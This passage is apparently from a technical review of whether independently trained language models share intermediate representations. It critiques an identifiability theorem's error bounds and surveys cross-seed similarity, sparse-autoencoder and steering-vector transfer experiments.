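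One could stack the states at all positions into one long vector, but the rigid motion could then mix positions, and D would be the width of the stream times the length of the text. Treating each position's vector separately is more plausible in the second half of a model like Llama 3.1 70B, where Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer had almost no effect on predictions at most of the later positions.

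The final normalization can also violate the lower bound. The states (7, 1) and (14, 2) are 7.1 apart but have the same final embedding. Normalization puts all final embeddings on a surface with one dimension fewer than the residual stream, so no map that meets the theorem's original assumptions can send a full-dimensional region of states into that surface.

### The matrix missing from the language-model case

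Nelson and colleagues apply the theorem to language models by taking the final embedding as the output. But step 1 requires the two models' outputs to be the same vector, and equal probabilities determine the final embedding only up to an invertible matrix A. They cite this linear result in their proof, then apply the theorem without accounting for A.

A counterexample shows that this gap is real. Suppose layer l is the final embedding, so the later layers do nothing and L = 0. The theorem would then guarantee an exact rigid motion between the two models. In the three-token example, two texts had the embeddings (−0.2, 1.4) and (1, 1) in the first model, which are 1.26 apart. To produce the same probabilities, the second model needed (1.0, 2.6) and (3, 3), which are 2.04 apart. Rigid motions preserve distances, so none can map the first model's embeddings to the second's.

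The repair is to include A in step 2, which makes T the composition of Φ, the inverse of A and the inverse of Φ′. If A changes distances by a factor of at most a, the bound becomes

c_D √(a(1 + L)² − 1) Δ.

In the example, a is 3, so the bound is 1.41 c_D Δ even when L = 0. Allowing one overall scale factor along with the rigid motion reduces a to 1.73.

For models with RMSNorm, we can avoid the extra factor by treating the normalized state, before the gains are applied, as the output. If these states are varied enough, models with equal probabilities have the same states up to a rotation or reflection, which preserves distances. The original constant then applies, but L must now describe the layers up to that point.

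The log-ratios could also be used as the output, since they are equal in both models, but L would then have to include the distortion of the unembedding. For GPT-2 Small, this would make L enormous, because some singular values of its unembedding are nearly zero.

### How small the distortion has to be

Nelson and colleagues give c_3 ≈ 18.8 for states with three coordinates. The table shows the guaranteed error for several values of L.

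| L | Bound on the error, in diameters |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 0.84 |
| 0.0014 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 |

An error of one diameter is as large as the distance between the model's two most different states, so the bound is useful only if L is below about 0.0014. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of the diameter, L would have to be about 0.000014.

The constant also grows quickly with the number of coordinates, D. We calculate from the recursive formula that Nelson and colleagues reproduce that c_D is larger than 5^(D/2). For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 coordinates, 5^(D/2) has 269 digits. Choi and Jung (2023) aimed to significantly improve the earlier bounds for bounded sets, so some of the constant's size probably comes from the method of proof. But as it stands, the theorem gives no usable error bound for any real language model.

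### What skip connections contribute

A block with a skip connection maps h to h + F(h). Suppose the branch F has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, so that the updates to two states a distance d apart differ by at most 0.1d. The block then multiplies distances by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Twelve such blocks can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.1¹² = 3.14 or shrink them by a factor of up to 1/0.9¹² = 3.54. The shrinking is the larger distortion, so 1 + L = 3.54 and L is about 2.5. Even with three coordinates, the bound would be about 64 diameters. For the bound to fall below one diameter, each branch would need a Lipschitz constant of about 0.00012.

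Skip connections still help a great deal, because without them each of these blocks would shrink every distance at least tenfold, and twelve blocks would shrink it at least a trillionfold. Skip connections also prevent such blocks from merging states. If two different states h and k merged, then h + F(h) = k + F(k), so their updates would differ by as much as the states do. That is impossible when the branch's constant is below 1. When the constant is above 1, the branch can cancel its input and so merge different states.

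Later layers can preserve distances even when the remainder is long, but a short remainder does not guarantee that they do. Two states of length 10 that are 0.01 apart might receive updates of (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). These updates are short compared with the states, but they increase the distance between them about a hundredfold.

Normalization also helps in pre-norm transformers. Each block reads the normalized state, so a small change in a long state barely changes the block's input. If a branch's constant is 5 when the state has a root mean square of 1, it is 0.1 when the root mean square is 50. As the stream grows, later blocks therefore become less sensitive to each unit of change, unless their weights grow to compensate.

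Nelson and colleagues argue more generally that common training methods push networks towards *dynamical isometry*, a state in which small changes to the input keep roughly the same size at the output. In this state, the singular values of the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes its response to such changes, are close to 1. They cite earlier work that links this property to weight decay and residual layers. If all singular values are within 0.1 of 1, their formula gives L = 0.22, still far too large for a useful bound. They did not measure the Jacobians of any transformer's layers.

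I expect the bound to be far from tight, even apart from c_D. The calculation for twelve blocks assumes that every block shrinks the same direction as much as it can, but one block may shrink a direction that another stretches.

The bound also doesn't account for the fact that distortions shared by the two models cancel out. If the later layers of both models multiply the first coordinate by 100 and leave the others unchanged, L is 99, but the two distortions cancel in T and the earlier states match perfectly. A small L is therefore sufficient for agreement but not necessary. Uniform stretching also counts towards L, although a single scale factor would remove it.

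### Experiments with autoencoders and image models

Nelson and colleagues tested the theorem's main prediction on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Their autoencoders reduced images of handwritten digits to two coordinates. The decoder's weight matrices preserved lengths, and its LeakyReLU activations left positive numbers unchanged and multiplied negative ones by a leak α. With three such layers, 1 + L is at most 1/α³, which is 1 for α = 1, 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 8 for α = 0.5. Setting α = 0 gives no upper bound.

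They trained pairs of autoencoders from different seeds at six values of α, ten times each, and excluded 11 of the 60 runs for poor reconstruction. For each decoder, they estimated L from its response to small changes in random directions. As L shrank, the error left after aligning the two models' codes with the best rigid motion fell towards zero. Training separate models for each digit produced a similar pattern. Models with a larger L reconstructed the images better, so better reconstruction does not explain the closer agreement at small L.

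This supports the direction of the prediction but doesn't show that distance preservation is the cause, because changing α also changes how nonlinear the network is, and at α = 1 it is completely linear. The curve that Nelson and colleagues fitted to the errors had a free slope and intercept, so it doesn't test the constant either. At α = 0.9, the guaranteed bound would already be more than five diameters.

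They also aligned pairs of larger pretrained models, using the same three fits and the same error measure as for the Pythia-160M seeds.

| Pair | Reordering with sign changes | Rigid fit | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

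Nelson and colleagues count the masked autoencoders as evidence of rigid alignment. But an arbitrary linear map removes 67% of the remaining error for the first pair and 54% for the second, compared with 13% for the two Pythia-160M seeds. The autoencoders' codes therefore seem to be considerably stretched relative to each other, and the theorem would treat that stretching as error. The comparison averages the codes of all patches in an image, whereas the decoder receives them separately. As in the Pythia comparison, the lack of held-out data favours the linear map.

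None of the experiments tested an intermediate layer of a language model. The Pythia and ResNet-18 comparisons both used the penultimate layer. The masked autoencoders come closest to testing the theorem on a large model, since a nonlinear decoder lies between the codes and the output.

Independently trained models also share some preferred directions, which a theorem about rigid motions cannot determine. Nelson and colleagues applied independent component analysis (ICA) to each model separately and then matched the resulting axes. ICA finds directions along which a representation's values are as statistically independent as possible. Matching these axes closed 25% of the gap between reordering and the rigid fit for Pythia, 59% and 38% for the autoencoders, and 40% for ResNet-18.

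### Why injectivity is not enough

The distance condition includes injectivity, which means that different inputs never lead to the same vector. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, a transformer has different final states at the last position for different texts up to a fixed length. The proof assumes that the initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution and that training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes below 1.

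The proof requires smooth components such as GELU, which make each state an analytic function of the weights. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues apply this to the squared distance between the final states of any two texts. They construct one setting of the weights that separates the texts, so the distance is not zero everywhere. The weights that give both texts the same final state therefore have volume zero. Since there are finitely many pairs of texts, the weights that do this for at least one pair also have volume zero. They also show that a gradient step cannot compress a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so training almost surely avoids these weights too.

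Collisions remain possible for special weights, for example if two tokens have identical embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. They also built an algorithm that recovers a text from one layer's states at all positions. It works from left to right and uses the model to test which token produces the observed state.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to each layer separately. Either some pair of texts collides for every choice of weights, or almost all choices keep all texts apart. The starting state belongs to the first case, because it depends only on the last token and perhaps its position. "A B" and "C B" therefore always begin with the same state at the second position. Once attention has brought in information from the first position, their states can differ.

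Von Strauss tested Llama-3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on texts from a collection of 100,000 and found no collisions at any layer. Rounding each coordinate of the states to 8 bits also caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in deeper layers. Exact injectivity therefore doesn't guarantee a useful separation between states.

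von Strauss also measured how far states move for each token that differs between two texts. This is a lower Lipschitz constant for the map from texts to states. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues instead needs a constant for the map from one layer's states to the output, which these measurements do not provide.

Injectivity guarantees an exact map between two models' states. If both models give different texts different states at layer l, we can define T by sending h_l(x) to h′_l(x) for every text x. T is well defined and invertible, but it may be no simpler than a lookup table. Two states 0.001 apart in one model could be 10 apart in the other, and T would then stretch that distance by a factor of 10,000.

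A matrix has much less freedom than an arbitrary map. For a model with 768 coordinates, it has about 590,000 entries, but matching the states of a million texts requires it to satisfy 768 million equations. Injectivity gives no reason to expect that any matrix satisfies them all. Injectivity also doesn't depend on the two models having equal outputs, so a map like T exists between a trained language model and an untrained one as well.

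## What independently trained models show, layer by layer

Existing theorems give no useful bound on how far the intermediate states of two real language models can differ. But researchers have compared many independently trained models directly, and those comparisons can show whether the models agree in the pattern that an output constraint would produce. If the constraint on the final embedding also constrains earlier layers through the residual stream, three things should hold.

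1. Two models should agree best at the last layer, and less well the further a layer is from the output.
2. A map fitted between the two models' last states should also match their earlier states.
3. Directions that the unembedding reads should agree better than directions it barely reads.

Models can also resemble each other because they learned from similar text, have the same architecture or process the same inputs. None of these causes predicts any of the three patterns in particular, so high similarity at a middle layer is weak evidence for an output constraint.

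### Agreement at different depths

Bali and colleagues trained GPT-style models in 26 configurations. They used 50 seeds for each configuration with 2, 4 or 8 layers, and five seeds for each with 12 layers. They ran the same 100 prompts through the models and recorded how each attention head spread its attention over the tokens. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of each model that differed only in its seed. A head's stability is the average cosine similarity between its attention pattern and those of its matches, so a stability of 1 means that every seed produced a head with the same pattern.

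In an 8-layer model, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5 and rose again towards the end. In the models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. An output constraint acting alone would make the first layer the least stable. The first layer is probably so stable because its attention depends only on tokens and positions, which are the same for every seed.

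Bali and colleagues measured the stability of the residual stream after each attention block, using a version of CKA with a nonlinear measure of similarity between inputs. They plot the scores by layer but don't list them. The scores were consistently higher than those for the stability of the heads in the same layer. However, head stability was measured by the cosine between attention patterns, which is on a different scale from CKA, so the gap doesn't show how much more stable the stream is.

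The 26 configurations are 13 architectures, each trained with Adam and with AdamW, which adds a form of weight decay. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models, while perplexity usually stayed almost the same, so how well the heads agree depends on more than how well the models predict. The added stability fits the finding by Braun and colleagues that small weights leave a linear network fewer possible hidden layers. The choice of optimizer had no major effect on the residual stream's stability.

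In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 open models from five developers, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's states at the last token of 2,048 web texts and found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. Their similarity score is the share of these neighbours that two layers have in common, which would be about 0.5% for unrelated layers. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model shared none.

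In every pair of models, layers at corresponding relative depths agreed more than other layers did. But the best match for a middle layer was about as good as for an early or late one, which contradicts the first prediction. Models from different developers usually have different vocabularies, so the identifiability theorem doesn't apply to most of these pairs, and something else must explain much of the agreement.

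One comparison does link late layers to outputs. The states of Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version were similar at all depths on web text, but on prompts that test instruction following, they were much less similar in the late layers. Instruction tuning is meant to change a model's outputs on such prompts, so the states changed most in the layers near those outputs. The early layers may have stayed similar only because the two versions started from the same weights and fine-tuning changed those layers little.

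The choice of measure can change the result. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared five pairs of BERT transformers that differed only in seed. Under a weighted form of CCA, changing the seed could alter representations more than a large change in depth. Under CKA, layer 7 of one model was closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) used a stricter measure that matches groups of neurons, and found almost no similarity in most convolutional layers of deep image networks but relatively high similarity near the input.

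Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, tested how well several similarity measures identify corresponding layers. They took five seeds each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium and used each measure to find the most similar layer in another model for every layer of one model. A match counted as correct if the two layers were at the same depth, which would happen by chance about 8% of the time for the small model and 4% for the medium one.

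| Measure | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 16% | 7% |
| CCA on the main directions (SVCCA) | 50% | 44% |
| Linear CKA | 69% | 61% |
| Cosine similarity to reference inputs | 87% | 78% |
| Overlap of ITDA dictionaries | 88% | 89% |

The last method builds a dictionary for each layer by repeatedly adding states that the current dictionary reconstructs badly. It then compares two dictionaries by which tokens in which texts their states came from.

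Linear regression does only slightly better than guessing, even though it allows exactly the maps that the identifiability theorem allows. This is probably because skip connections carry most information forward, so a flexible linear map can predict a layer about equally well from several others. A good linear fit at a middle layer may therefore not be specific to that layer, which makes the first prediction hard to test with regression.

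### A separate rotation at each layer

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a model with six layers and 512 coordinates, at seven points in the residual stream. The main tool was the sparse autoencoder, which has an encoder that turns a state into the strengths of many simple features and a decoder that rebuilds the state by adding up the features' directions, weighted by those strengths.

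McCann trained an autoencoder on one seed's states and applied it to the other seeds' states. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and negative for one worse than always guessing the average state. The scores were negative from the third layer onwards. McCann then rotated the other seeds' states with a Procrustes fit at each point, and the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

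The same thing happened in much smaller models that processed sequences of brackets. Each had two layers, 64 coordinates and about 104,000 weights. McCann trained one group of five from independent starting points. In another group, four models used the fifth one's trained input and output weights, which stayed frozen. The table gives the ranges over points inside each model. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of R − I, where R is the fitted rotation and I is the identity.

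| Models | Score without rotation | Score after rotation | Distance from identity | Distance for a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, nine seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Small models, independent | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.8 to 11.25 | 11.3 |
| Small models, frozen input and output | Below 0 | 0.976 to 0.990 | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.3 |

McCann found that the eigenvalues of the rotations fitted between Pythia seeds were statistically indistinguishable from those of random rotations. This is unsurprising, because a transformer's function stays the same when its whole residual stream rotates, so nothing makes two seeds have the same coordinates.

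McCann concludes that the best map between seeds is orthogonal, but the experiment can't show this because a Procrustes fit is restricted to orthogonal maps. When Nelson and colleagues fitted both an orthogonal map and an unrestricted linear map between two Pythia-160M seeds, the unrestricted map left somewhat less error.

Restored reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the small models, the autoencoders scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real states, almost as high as on the real states themselves. A rotation could therefore restore most of the score by aligning only the two models' main directions of variation, even if the states of individual texts did not match.

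A more demanding test is whether the same feature is active on the same tokens in both models. For the Pythia seeds, the average correlation between feature strengths rose from at most 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. So a rotation recovers a substantial part, but far from all, of what the seeds have in common.

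The correlation was lowest at the last point before the unembedding, which is the opposite of the first prediction, so agreement up to a rotation need not increase towards the output. This doesn't contradict the identifiability theorem, because the outputs don't determine the length of the last state and these seeds' outputs were not equal.

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the idea that the states of different seeds differ by a random rotation, because the decoder directions needed to rebuild those states should then differ by the same rotation. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the decoder directions learned on one Pythia seed had a counterpart on another seed with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was above 0.9, without any rotation. In 512 dimensions, the best of about 4,000 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given vector.

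McCann explains the discrepancy by saying that the decoders agree and only the encoders fail to transfer, but both work with vectors in the same space. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights, and many of their decoder directions may have barely moved, which would explain the match without any similarity between the language models. The paper has a single author, and the discrepancy needs an independent check before anyone relies on the paper's more precise claims.

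### Looking for one map across all layers

McCann fitted a new rotation at every point in the stream, so the results don't test the second prediction. Comparing the fitted rotations between layers could provide a first test. By the same distance measure, they would be near zero apart if a single rotation held for the whole stream, while two unrelated random rotations of 512 coordinates are about 32 apart.

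Applying the last layer's rotation to the earlier states would be a better test than measuring the distance between two rotations, which counts every direction equally, even those in which the states hardly vary. If the remaining error at an earlier layer were close to the error under that layer's own rotation, the second prediction would hold there. No published study seems to have done this for independently trained language models.

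Theus and colleagues come closest, using a single rotation for the whole residual stream. The table gives the loss barrier, which is the extra loss from blending two models' weights, after aligning the models in different ways. The vision transformers classified small photographs, and the two GPT-2-style models had six layers and 512 coordinates.

| Alignment before blending | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
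|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights, with one rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained alignment, stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained alignment, with one rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Every method that matches weights or trains the alignment also pairs up attention heads and hidden neurons. Even with a barrier of 0.41, blending the language models raises perplexity by about 50%.

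Weight matching computes a rotation from the weights along the residual stream, without running either model. Before any training, this rotation removes almost two thirds of the language models' barrier, and training the alignment then changes it only slightly. This is good evidence that one rotation captures something common to the weights at different layers.

This is not yet evidence that the last layer determines that rotation, because the weight matching uses all layers at once and the trained version adjusts the rotation to improve the blended model's predictions. Theus and colleagues also could not compare it with separate rotations for different layers, because an ordinary transformer's skip connections do not allow them. A more direct test would fit the rotation to the unembeddings alone and then measure the barrier.

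Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found the matrix that best maps the unembeddings of 100,000 tokens in one model to those in another model of a different size. They then applied this matrix, fitted at the output, to steering vectors from the first model's hidden layers and added the results to the second model's hidden layers. They tested steering for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in the Llama 3 family, and whether steering reduced toxic text in the GPT-2 family. They report that steering vectors transfer between models in both families.

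Strictly, their matrix is the wrong one for states, because it is fitted to unembeddings. The identifiability theorem relates final embeddings by a matrix A but unembeddings by its inverse transpose. In the three-token example, the direction (1, 0) in the second model corresponds to (0.67, −0.33) in the first, but the matrix fitted to unembeddings would send it to (2, 1), which is 53 degrees away. The two matrices agree up to scale only when A is a rotation times a scale factor. That should be roughly true for RMSNorm models whose gains are nearly uniform, which may be why the method works.

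However, successful steering doesn't show that the models' hidden states use matching coordinates. The skip connections carry an added vector straight to the unembedding. If the vector raises the logits of certain words in the first model, and the map between the models matches their unembeddings, the mapped vector will tend to raise the logits of the same words in the second model, whatever coordinates its middle layers use. A linear probe would be a better test because it would have to read a property from the second model's own states.

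The Llama models are also not fully independent. Meta says it made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B model and then training them on the predictions of larger models. The GPT-2 results do not have this problem.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also transfers steering vectors from small models to large ones, but it fits its map directly to hidden states. This can test whether a linear map relates two middle layers, but not whether the outputs determine that map. The method adds the map's constant shift to each steering vector. That shift should cancel, because a steering vector is a difference between states, so adding it gives every transferred vector the same unwanted offset.

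A comparison of embedding tables gives clearer support for a constraint at the output. Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated these similarities across models. In the Llama models with separate input and output tables, the correlations were high for the output table but low for the input table. This is consistent with the theorem, because equal outputs constrain the unembeddings but not a separate input table. Most of the Gemma 2 models had low correlations despite being in one family, so a shared developer and tokenizer do not guarantee agreement.

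### Freezing the input and output weights

McCann's small models with frozen weights are a more direct test of the argument from additive layers. They have the same starting vectors and unembeddings, and each one's outputs are close to the correct answers (an average KL divergence of at most about 0.0002). An autoencoder trained on one model failed on the others at every internal point. If their final embeddings had to match exactly and that constraint extended to every earlier layer, their internal states should have matched without any rotation, and the autoencoder should have worked on all of them.

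This counts against a strong version of the argument, but the models do not meet the theorem's assumptions. At each position, they output the type of the current token, the number of open brackets and whether the sequence is valid so far. These outputs provide at most 48 independent log-ratios, even counting the unused entries in the 40-token vocabulary, while the stream has 64 coordinates. The diversity condition therefore fails, and at least 16 dimensions of the last state affect the outputs only through that state's length.

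The outputs also put nearly all the probability on one answer. As in the compass example, the KL divergence can therefore be tiny even when the logits of unlikely answers differ greatly. However, the unembeddings can't be swapped as they were in that example, because the weights are frozen.

The distance from the identity can be misleading too. If a rotation left k of the 64 directions unchanged and mixed the others at random, its distance would be about √(128 − 2k). By this calculation, McCann's range of 9.4 to 10.7 corresponds to between 7 and 20 unchanged directions, compared with between 1 and 6 for the models with nothing frozen. So freezing the input and output weights may have fixed a modest part of the interior, even though the fitted rotations still look nearly random overall. The experiment cannot separate the effects of freezing the input weights and freezing the output weights.

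McCann also compared two checkpoints from a single training run of the small model, and the result shows how much this distance depends on directions in which the states barely vary. At the input, the fitted rotation was 10.4 from the identity, nearly as far as a random rotation. Yet the autoencoder transferred between the checkpoints without any rotation, scoring at least 0.90 at every point, so the fitted rotation must have been almost arbitrary in those directions. The distance fell with depth to about 3 at the late points. The first prediction suggests a change in that direction, but two checkpoints from one run do not show what independent training would produce.

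The third prediction concerns directions that the output depends on. McCann built three steering vectors from one model with frozen weights and added them, unchanged, to the other models just before the last feed-forward block.

| What the vector changes | Transfer to the other models |
|---|---|
| Number of open brackets | Almost perfect, at 1.02 times the original effect |
| Whether the sequence is invalid | Needs about four times the strength for the same effect |
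| Signal for a closing bracket | Much more disruptive, at 8.4 times the original effect |

The first and third rows fit the prediction. The frozen output weights use the number of open brackets directly, while the signal for a closing bracket is mostly internal. But the validity vector transferred only partly, even though the output weights also use it. McCann suggests that the last feed-forward block processes validity differently in each model. Three vectors are too few to tell whether use by the output weights explains how well a vector transfers.

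The almost perfect transfer in the first row has the same weakness as the steering experiments by Lee and colleagues. Only one block remains after the point where McCann adds the vector, and the skip connection carries the vector around that block to output weights that all the models share. The vector could therefore have the same effect even if the models represented the number of open brackets differently at that point.

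Three steering vectors each changed the outputs of other Pythia seeds, which share no weights with the original model, 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann calls this transfer "inverted", but KL divergence, the measure used, gives only the size of a change, not its direction, and a vector that has no meaning in a model can also disrupt its outputs. McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before transferring them, but gives results only for unrotated ones.

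### Similarity without similar outputs

Two models with the same architecture and training text can still have dissimilar states. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with the same two-layer architecture on an artificial language, one to predict the next token and another to judge whether sentences were grammatical. For each layer, they measured how much a model's states differed between every pair of inputs, then correlated these differences between models.

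The correlation was only 0.08 in both layers. A third model, trained on both tasks, was more similar to each of the others.

| Models compared | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and grammar | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Both tasks and prediction | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Both tasks and grammar | 0.36 | 0.54 |

What a model has to output therefore affects its states at both layers. Yang and colleagues note that the two tasks also needed somewhat different training inputs, so the outputs may not explain the whole difference. The result also does not show that equal outputs would be enough to make the states agree, because a training objective can shape hidden layers in ways the final outputs do not require.

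Wolfram and Schein also show that the middle layers of different models can be similar even when the outputs differ. They gave one model English passages from books and another model German translations of the same passages, so the correct next tokens were in different languages. Layers at corresponding depths were still weakly similar, and the models' middle layers were more similar to one another than to early or late layers. The shared content of the passages explains this more plausibly than the outputs do.

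They also repeated the main comparison with 2,048 random strings of letters, digits and punctuation. Early and late layers of different models still agreed, mostly because they grouped together strings that ended in the same few characters. The middle layers did not agree, and the pattern of agreement at corresponding depths disappeared. If architecture alone made middle layers similar, they should have agreed on random strings too, so the agreement on ordinary text probably reflects what the models learned from similar training data.

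Even untrained networks can appear similar, because similar inputs tend to produce similar states in almost any network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) corrects similarity scores for the similarity of the inputs. It tested whether each measure could distinguish pairs of trained networks from a baseline of 50 image networks with random weights. In the early blocks, the corrected measures distinguished more of the trained pairs than ordinary CKA did. A high CKA score at an early layer can therefore come partly from the inputs. This could hide a drop in agreement at layers further from the output, so comparisons across depth need a baseline of untrained networks at every layer.

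### Comparisons with and without skip connections

The argument from additive layers depends on skip connections, so removing them should weaken any agreement between seeds that the output constraint produces in earlier layers. A direct test would be to train several seeds of a network with skip connections and several without, until their outputs are nearly equal, and then compare how agreement between seeds changes with depth in each kind. No such experiment seems to exist for transformers. It would be difficult, partly because deep networks without skip connections are much harder to train.

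Image networks provide indirect evidence. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) compared layers of ResNet-50 across different starting points. States just after neighbouring skip connections were very similar, while layers inside the blocks mostly resembled only themselves. This matches the contrast that Bali and colleagues found between the residual stream and attention heads. But skip connections make neighbouring states similar by carrying most of each state forward, as Gahtan and colleagues also showed for language models. The result therefore doesn't require any constraint from the output.

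Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, studied networks with and without skip connections, but compared only layers of the same network. They used the fact that rotations can change cosine similarity but not CKA. In a vision transformer with 384 coordinates, the two measures followed similar trends as layers got closer to the last one. The researchers concluded that there is little or no rotation between layers, and used simpler feed-forward networks with and without skip connections to check that the skip connections were responsible.

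Similar trends don't prove that the layers share coordinates. In the version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the states of distant layers were almost perpendicular on average, even after subtracting each layer's mean state. The evidence for shared coordinates is therefore much better for neighbouring layers than for early and late ones. It also comes only from comparing layers within the same network. Two networks could each have little rotation between their own layers and still store different information in them.

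Jiang and colleagues also developed a training method that could make intermediate layers identifiable. It applies the last layer's classifier to every layer and trains the network to give correct answers at all of them. They used it on vision transformers, BERT and GPT-2. If two language models trained this way had equal outputs at every layer and their unembeddings met the diversity condition, the identifiability theorem would apply to the normalized state at each layer. The matrix in the theorem's proof depends only on the two models' unembeddings, so it would be the same at every layer. It is unknown how closely trained models would approach this case, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare different seeds and early layers usually lack the capacity to match the last layer's predictions.
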